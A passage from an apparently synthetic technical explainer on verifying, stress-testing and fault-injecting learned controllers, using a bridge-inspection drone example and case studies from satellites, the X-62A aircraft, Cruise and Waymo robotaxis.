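For example, a network with two neurons might set the drone's approach speed from x, the drone's distance in metres beyond the seven-metre limit. The speed in m/s is ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The engineer wants to prove that the speed never exceeds 1.5 m/s for x between 0 and 2.

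Constraint solving treats each neuron as either on or off and looks for a violation in each case. If the second neuron is off, x is at most 1 and the speed equals x. If it is on, the speed is x − (x − 1) = 1. The speed cannot exceed 1.5 in either case, so the property holds. This method gives an exact answer, but n neurons can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of on and off states. Solvers skip many of these combinations, but the worst-case time still grows exponentially with n.

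Bound propagation is faster but less precise. The first neuron's output lies between 0 and 2 and the second's between 0 and 1, so the simplest method bounds the speed between −1 and 2. These bounds neither prove nor refute the property. Splitting the inputs into the ranges 0 to 1, 1 to 1.5 and 1.5 to 2 gives upper bounds of 1, 1.5 and 1.5, which prove it. More advanced tools, such as the one in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), typically need fewer splits because their linear bounds reflect how both neurons depend on x.

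Policies that act on camera images are harder to verify because an engineer cannot easily describe every acceptable image as a region. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) instead uses recorded runs to estimate, with a stated probability, how far a change of camera position can shift the robot's actions. The guarantee covers only camera positions drawn from the same distribution as the recordings, so it would not cover a camera knocked well out of place.

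Most of these tools examine one decision at a time, and only three entries in Marzari and colleagues' comparison cover several steps. A policy can pass all the single-step checks and still fail, because small errors build up or because the dangerous decision came long before the crash.

### Verification and repair of a complete controller

Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, analyse a learned controller together with the motion it causes. Their controller rounds its inputs, which divides the state space into finitely many cells with one action each. The verifier begins with boxes that cover all the starting states. It moves each box forward under its cell's action and splits the result wherever it crosses into another cell. If no box touches an unsafe state, including between decisions, the controller is safe for the number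 of steps analysed, and if a further step adds no new states, it is safe indefinitely.

If the check fails, their program ReachECO tries to repair the controller. Suppose a vehicle's controller chooses an action once a second and the vehicle brakes at 5 m/s². The verifier finds that the vehicle can be 20 metres from an obstacle at 15 m/s, when it needs 22.5 metres to stop. A different action would be too late by then, so ReachECO goes back to the previous decision, 35 metres from the obstacle, and finds that braking there works. It changes the action for that cell and leaves the others unchanged, whereas retraining the network could introduce new failures elsewhere. It then repeats the forward analysis, because the change affects which states the vehicle can reach. Several failures may require different actions in the same cell, so the program has to find a set of changes that resolves them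 all.

Kresse and colleagues prove that the procedure always ends and that any controller it certifies is safe under the model. The procedure can also end without an answer. A failed check doesn't prove that a controller is unsafe, because the boxes may include states the vehicle can never reach.

ReachECO repaired unsafe controllers on three simulated tasks: adaptive cruise control, docking and driving a car in two dimensions. These tasks are much simpler than controlling a drone with several sensors and possible faults. For degraded service, an engineer would have to repeat the analysis at each service level, assuming the weakest brakes allowed at that level and covering every state in which the vehicle may enter it.

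### Does the code meet its deadline?

Timing analysis computes an upper limit on a program's running time from the compiled code and a model of the processor. The longest time measured in tests is not an upper limit, because the tests may not have included the slowest case. The analysis becomes difficult when programs share a processor or when a calculation repeats until it finds an answer, as in many optimizers.

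Suppose the drone has 100 milliseconds for each decision. Reading the sensors takes 20 milliseconds, the policy 15, the shield 30 and sending the command 20, for a total of 85. If the processor halves its speed to avoid overheating, the policy and shield take 90 milliseconds instead of 45, and the total rises to 130. The engineer therefore has to check that decisions meet the deadline at the slowest processor speed each service level allows.

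Some designs make it easier to finish the check in time. Feng and colleagues' shield mostly evaluates fixed formulas, and it added at most 15 percent to the running time in training. Kresse and colleagues' controller consists mainly of small lookup tables. A table with six binary inputs stores 64 bits, and a fixed circuit of such tables has a predictable delay. *Verification for Machine Learning, Autonomy, and Neural Networks Survey* (Xiang, Musau and colleagues, 2018) describes a reachability algorithm that quickly produces a safe but loose result and improves it while time remains. With any design, the software can send a stored fallback command if the check isn't finished in time.

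### What each method can handle

| Method | Guarantee | States | Size | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realizability check | A permitted action always exists | Continuous | 23 distance readings in the robot test; harder with every added rule | Predictable motion |
| Probabilistic model checking | Probability of a violation over a mission | Discrete | Up to billions with the most advanced methods | Correct transition probabilities |
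| Reachability analysis | No violation for a number of steps, or indefinitely if the set stops growing | Continuous | Small vehicle models; sets tend to get looser over time | Valid bounds on disturbances and model errors |
| Constraint solving | Exact answer for one decision | Continuous | Small networks | The input region covers the real readings |
| Bound propagation | Proof for one decision, or no answer | Continuous | Larger networks | The input region covers the real readings |
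| Hybrid-system proof | No violation over any number of cycles | Continuous and discrete | A few equations; any size of network | Correct equations and parameter bounds |

No single method covers all four claims. For the bridge drone, a reasonable combination is a realizability check for each level, a hybrid-system proof or reachability analysis for the distance rule, model checking for the whole mission, and timing analysis for the code. Network verification matters most if a network's output, such as a vision network's estimate of the distance to a girder, reaches the motors or the shield without another check.

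### The gap between the model and the machine

All these methods verify a model of the system. Feng and colleagues' theorem, for example, applies only to what they call compatible environments, where every change of state in the real system is one that the model allows and measurement errors follow the stated distribution. Both conditions are facts about the physical world, so logic cannot establish them. The model may also be wrong in ways that nobody notices. Xiang and colleagues consider it unrealistic to verify every part of an autonomous system, and see more promise in monitoring it during operation.

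Software that raises an alarm and changes service level whenever readings contradict the model lets the system respond to a mismatch it would otherwise miss, but the alarm has to come early enough. Suppose the train's shield assumes braking of 0.85 m/s², but wear has reduced it to 0.7. If the train first brakes 235 metres before its stopping point, it needs 286 metres and overruns by about 50, however quickly the monitor responds. The train therefore has to test its brakes beforehand, as the drone does with its test stops. If each reading has a standard error of 0.1 m/s², a healthy brake would produce a reading of 0.7 or lower about 7 percent of the time. Averaging 16 readings reduces the standard error to 0.025, which is small enough to distinguish the wear from noise. At ten readings a second, the test takes 1.6 seconds.

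Some assumptions can fail without warning. For example, a monitor can't show that next week's strongest gust will stay within the model's bound. The engineer should therefore list every assumption in the proofs, the measurement that would reveal its failure, and how long that measurement takes. If no measurement can reveal a failure in time, the machine needs a wider safety margin or a limit on where and when it operates.

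## Test the degraded modes and read the evidence from deployed systems

Testing can reveal a mismatch between the model and the machine earlier than a monitor, which can detect one only while the machine is running. To find the mismatch, the engineer has to deliberately break parts of the system and watch how the agent, the shield and the fallback behave together.

### Break each part on purpose

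A fault-injection test adds a fault to a working system. For the bridge drone, a program can freeze a range finder's reading at five metres or cut the power to one motor. A thorough campaign has these steps:

1. Inject each fault alone, at every service level where it can occur.
2. Inject faults in pairs. The second fault should sometimes arrive with the first, sometimes during the switch to a lower level, and sometimes after it.
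3. Repeat each case at the worst moment, such as when the drone is flying towards a girder at full speed.
4. Repeat each case with detection delayed, up to the specified limit and beyond it.
5. Remove the fault, let the system return to full service, and then bring the fault back.

Faults injected at random times rarely hit the worst moment. Suppose a motor fault is dangerous only during one three-second window of a 17-minute flight. A fault injected at a random time falls in that window about once in 340 flights. The engineer can instead save the simulator's state every tenth of a second, restart from each saved state with the fault present, and keep the cases in which the drone came closest to a girder.

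Testing longer delays shows how little extra delay causes a violation. The drone's seven-metre distance at level 1 allows half a second for detecting a fault and switching, so a test that stops at half a second would pass. If detection and switching take a full second, the drone can travel 3 metres before braking and 2.25 metres while braking. With 0.25 metres of sensor error, it stops 1.5 metres from the girder, half the required distance.

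| What to record | What it reveals |
|---|---|
| Violations, with their size and duration | Whether the thresholds hold |
| Closest approach to each threshold | Whether a pass was comfortable or lucky |
| Blocked actions | How much the system relies on the shield |
| Time at each service level, and number of switches | Missed faults, overlong stays and oscillation |
| Lost function | Whether safety came from giving up the task |

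The last row matters because a drone that lands at every brief reflection will have no violations and inspect no bridges.

### How many missions are enough

If each mission has an independent probability p of a violation, the chance of n missions without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95 percent confidence that p is below 1 in 1,000, this chance must be at most 5 percent when p is exactly 0.001:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999, which gives 2,995 missions without a violation.

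If only 1 percent of ordinary missions are degraded, collecting 2,995 degraded ones takes about 300,000 missions. At 17 minutes each, that is 85,000 flight hours, or nearly ten years of continuous flying. Injecting a fault into every mission cuts the flight time to about 850 hours.

A drone will pass reliably only if its true violation rate is far below the limit. At a rate of 1 in 2,000, it would complete 2,995 missions without a violation only 22 percent of the time. To pass nine times in ten, it needs a rate of about 1 in 28,000. The engineer can choose a longer test that allows one violation in about 4,740 missions, or two in about 6,300, but must choose it before the first flight, because extending a failed test until it passes invalidates the 95 percent confidence level.

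The result applies only to the mixture of faults in the test, so it can miss a rare fault that always causes a violation. Ten faults give ten single cases and 45 pairs. Testing these 55 cases separately takes about 165,000 missions, or 3,000 per case. Even then, a case with a violation rate at the limit has a 5 percent chance of passing. For 95 percent confidence in all 55 results together, each case needs about 7,000 missions.

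Missions also count in full only if their outcomes are independent. Suppose a team flies 3,000 missions in 30 batches of 100, each batch on one day with one drone, and the outcomes within a batch have a correlation of 0.1. The standard correction divides the total by 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9, so the 3,000 missions provide about as much evidence as 275 independent ones.

Engineers need to count the worst-moment tests separately, because those tests are designed to find failures. To estimate a violation rate, they have to inject faults at times that reflect real operation. They can then multiply the violation rate in degraded missions by the frequency of faults to get the risk for ordinary missions. The fault frequency has to come from field data.

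### Why simulation does not remove the problem

A simulator can run 385,000 missions, but they all share its assumptions. Suppose 0.2 percent of real degraded missions involve a fault that nobody put into the simulator, and every one of those missions ends in a violation. The real violation rate in degraded missions is then at least 0.2 percent, however many simulated missions succeed. The simulator can also model a fault too simply, for example by freezing a sensor permanently when the real sensor would freeze and recover every few seconds.

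Hardware tests can check the simulator with far fewer runs, because the engineer can compare measurements with its predictions instead of waiting for violations. Suppose the simulator predicts a stopping distance of 2.25 metres with a worn motor. If 20 real stops, which can be done away from any girder, average 2.6 metres with a standard deviation of 0.1, the simulator is wrong.

### Agents that relearn after a fault

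Some researchers let the agent keep learning after a fault. In *Enhancing Hardware Fault Tolerance in Machines with Reinforcement Learning Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Schoepp, Taghian and colleagues (2024) trained agents on two fault-free simulated robots, injected six faults one at a time, and continued training. They compared two common algorithms, running each experiment 30 times. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) learns only from its latest data, while soft actor-critic (SAC) also reuses stored experience.

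Four of the faults affected one leg of a four-legged robot that had to run forward as fast as possible. These are the average rewards per episode for PPO when it kept both its trained network and its stored data:

| Fault | Immediately | After about 4 hours of robot time | After 17 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hip limited to 10 degrees of movement | 3,075 | 4,159 | 5,397 |
| Ankle limited to 5 degrees of movement | 1,200 | 2,139 | 5,578 |
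| Half of the lower leg broken off | 811 | 2,374 | 5,179 |
| Lower leg broken but still attached | 6,167 | 5,464 | 5,964 |

In the last row, the robot ran well right after the fault but worse after four hours of relearning. SAC often relearned faster than PPO. With the damaged ankle, SAC took 1.2 days to reach a performance level that took PPO 10.1 days.

The other two faults affected a robot arm that had to reach a target. Rewards closer to zero are better. When the elbow overshot every command, PPO recovered to about −0.7 within 0.6 hours. When a shoulder sensor was stuck at one value, PPO stayed at −47 if it kept its trained network and reached only −20 if it started afresh. SAC reached about −23. The stuck-sensor results do not fit Schoepp and colleagues' summary that the arm recovered to near-normal performance within minutes.

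Recovering performance also does not guarantee safety. The rewards are averages, and the agent earns them by trying actions on a damaged machine. The experiments had no safety thresholds and assumed that something else had already detected the fault. Schoepp and colleagues write that current methods generally do not guarantee safe behaviour, especially after unforeseen faults.

A drone with 14 minutes at level 1 cannot relearn to fly with a worn motor while in the air, because relearning takes four hours. The fallback has to land the drone first. Engineers can then retrain the agent in a simulator, with a shield computed for the damaged drone, and test it again before it returns to service.

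Training a policy for a fault in advance avoids the wait, because the policy is ready as soon as the software detects that fault. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies for Underactuated Satellite Attitude Control*, El Hariry, Cini and colleagues (2025) trained policies to turn a simulated satellite with all three of its reaction wheels (the spinning wheels that rotate it) working and with one failed.

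### A learned controller in orbit

Unplanned faults often occur in real hardware. *LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) reports the first successful use of a learned controller to point a satellite in orbit. According to *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy* (2026), an earlier European attempt ran the supporting software in orbit without the AI algorithm.

The satellite, InnoCube, weighs 4.2 kilograms. The agent trained entirely in simulation, where the satellite's modelled mass distribution was varied by up to 15 percent. In orbit, the reaction wheels behaved in ways the simulation did not include. They did not respond to commands for up to about 20 seconds after being switched on, sometimes stopped responding at low speeds, and occasionally reported sudden jumps in speed that had not happened.

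The agent had to turn the satellite and hold it within 1 degree of the target on each axis for at least 15 seconds:

| Test | Learned controller | Satellite's default controller |
|---|---|---|
| Same turn repeated | 7 of 7 | 3 of 7 |
| Varied turns | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |

The comparison favours the learned controller because the default controller was designed for a mission that needed much less accuracy. When the target was relaxed to 2 degrees, the default controller also completed every turn. The satellite measured its direction only by adding up gyroscope readings, so part of any pointing error could have gone unnoticed.

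In the repeated turns, the learned controller took an average of 66 seconds to settle, compared with 34 in simulation. It coped with the wheel faults, but a drone that took twice as long as predicted to stop could hit something. Thirteen successes are also compatible with a failure rate of up to 21 percent.

A separate monitor, the Safety Cage, would have switched the agent off if a wheel spun too fast or the InnoCube satellite turned at more than 20 degrees per second. The agent never triggered it, which is good evidence about the agent on these turns but leaves the monitor's response untested in orbit. The fallback was also unusually easy to provide, because the satellite still generates enough power when it tumbles with its actuators off.

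### Learned pilots and a safety filter on the X-62A

The X-62A is a modified F-16 fighter that the US Air Force uses to test flight software. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) reports that machine-learning agents controlled it during a programme of 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. In mock combat, the X-62A and a crewed F-16 came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Human pilots aboard the X-62A could take over using a safety switch, but did not have to during these dogfights.

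Flight-critical software underwent more than 100,000 lines of changes over the 21 flights, according to the account from Edwards Air Force Base, so the flights were not repeated tests of one system. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, the aircraft's safety trip system allows a team to update an agent and fly it again within hours. This is the practical benefit of run-time assurance, but it means that a clean record is evidence about the whole arrangement, including the pilots, and only weak evidence about any one version of the agent.

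A later series on the same aircraft tested the protection itself. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a filter that repeatedly simulates a backup turn and measures the smallest margin h that the turn would leave. It then sends the aircraft

(1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, with λ = e^(−βh),

where β sets how early the filter intervenes. Far from any limit, the pilot has almost full control. At the edge, h is zero and the backup command takes over completely.

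In September 2024, a human pilot tried to break the limits. The filter completed all 14 test points over five flights. In the altitude test, it kept the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet. It limited g-forces by capping the pilot's command at 4 g, because in its model of the aircraft the force never overshoots the command. The real aircraft did overshoot, and exceeded the limits by fractions of a g. Singletary and colleagues count the test as a success, but an assessor with a hard threshold would record a violation and ask for a lower cap.

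None of these trials combined a learning agent with deliberately injected faults and a safety component that had to intervene. The satellite trial came closest, with real wheel faults, but its monitor did not have to intervene. The filter on the X-62A had to intervene heavily, but a human was flying and the aircraft had no faults. An engineer seeking approval for the bridge drone would have to run a test that combines all three elements.

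### What robotaxis can show

Robotaxis have operated under degraded service much more than these aircraft and satellites, but the companies publish little about how the cars make decisions. Waymo researchers reported in *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022) that adding reinforcement learning to imitation of human drivers cut failures in the hardest simulated situations by more than 38 percent. In December 2025, the company wrote that it trains its driving software partly with reinforcement learning in simulation. Waymo did not specify in either account which decisions on the road come from a learned policy. Robotaxi incidents are therefore useful evidence about fallbacks and fleet operation but weak evidence about reinforcement learning.

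Much of that evidence concerns the minimal risk condition. SAE International, the engineering body that publishes the widely used levels of driving automation, defines it as "a stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The definition does not specify where the car stops or what it does on the way there.

### A pull-over that dragged a pedestrian

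On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

Cruise commissioned an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which published its report in January 2024 with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. Exponent found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, after which it was designed to move the car out of the lane. The woman's legs were in a side camera's view throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them.

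The manoeuvre that was supposed to reduce risk caused much of the harm. It relied on the unstated environment assumption that nobody was under the car. In Wuhan, the danger came from cars that stayed where they had stopped, so neither moving nor staying put is safe in every case. Before a car moves after a collision, it needs positive evidence that the space around and beneath it is clear. Without that evidence, it should stay still and call for help, and the engineer should treat the blocked lane as a separate risk.

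Ordinary driving would rarely have exposed this error. In its recall of 950 cars, Cruise estimated that a collision with a similar risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A fault-injection test could have exposed it in an afternoon by placing a dummy under a test car and giving the software a collision report with the wrong side of impact. The new software kept the car stationary in such cases.

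California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. The DMV said Cruise had not initially shown it the footage of the dragging. This is a reason for assessors to ask for complete logs as well as a company's summary of an incident.

### Many vehicles can degrade at once

In the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, a backlog of confirmation requests exposed a weakness that tests on a single car would have missed. Waymo said it had introduced these requests as a precaution in its early deployment and was adapting them to its present scale. It also planned to give the cars information about power cuts so they could cross junctions with unlit traffic lights more decisively.

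A simple model shows how suddenly such a system can fail. Suppose 500 cars each need an answer once every 50 minutes, and the remote staff can give 20 answers a minute. Ten requests arrive each minute, so hardly any car waits. In a power cut, each moving car needs an answer every ten minutes, so 50 requests a minute arrive at first. The queue grows until 300 cars are standing still. The other 200 then send 20 requests a minute, which the staff can just manage, but each car waits about 15 minutes for an answer, whereas a test with one car would have shown a wait of seconds.

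Long waits can cause further failures. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars became stranded in heavy traffic after a fireworks display in San Francisco. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that some ran out of power and needed towing. One car with passengers drove over a lit firework, but nobody was hurt. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reports that San Francisco's mayor raised the gridlock with the state. The bridge drone's time limits at each service level guard against failures caused by long waits.

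Another shared cause followed on 18 November, when a storm flooded streets in San Francisco. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that several Waymo cars could not get through and caused traffic jams, and that the company paused its service there. Pausing the fleet is itself a lower service level, so it needs an entry condition, such as a flood warning, that takes effect before the first car gets stuck.

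An engineer should inject one fault into a simulation of the whole fleet, including its remote staff, radio network and charging stations. A power cut that affects 500 cars counts statistically as close to a single test, because the outcomes share a cause.

### When a regulator lowers the service level

Some cars stay at full service because they receive no signal that conditions have changed. In November 2026, California's DMV banned Waymo from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes two incidents behind the decision. In one, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101. The other involved police vehicles on Highway 280. A video showed a Waymo car trying to pass officers who were slowing traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt and no car collided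 at the construction site.

The ban took effect on 11 November and, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, will last until Waymo corrects the problems. The company also paused freeway driving elsewhere. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that Waymo had offered freeway rides in five areas. In effect, people, rather than the cars themselves, moved the entire fleet to a lower service level.

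The case is also evidence about recovery. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was the second time in 2026 that Waymo had halted freeway rides in California over safety. The DMV found that Waymo's cars had kept entering construction zones despite corrective actions and restrictions. To show that the cause is gone, Waymo would have to test the updated software on many different closures, both on a test track and in simulation, including closures with missing cones or signs.

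Texas has taken a broader approach. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reports that new rules require licences and emergency response plans, after robotaxis blocked first responders. The state law behind them, Senate Bill 2807, also requires a company to state that its vehicles can reach a minimal risk condition if the driving system fails. Under SAE's definition, a car that stops across the entrance to a fire station could meet that requirement. So an emergency plan has to cover who can move the car, how quickly, and whether they can still do so when a hundred other cars have stopped at the same time.
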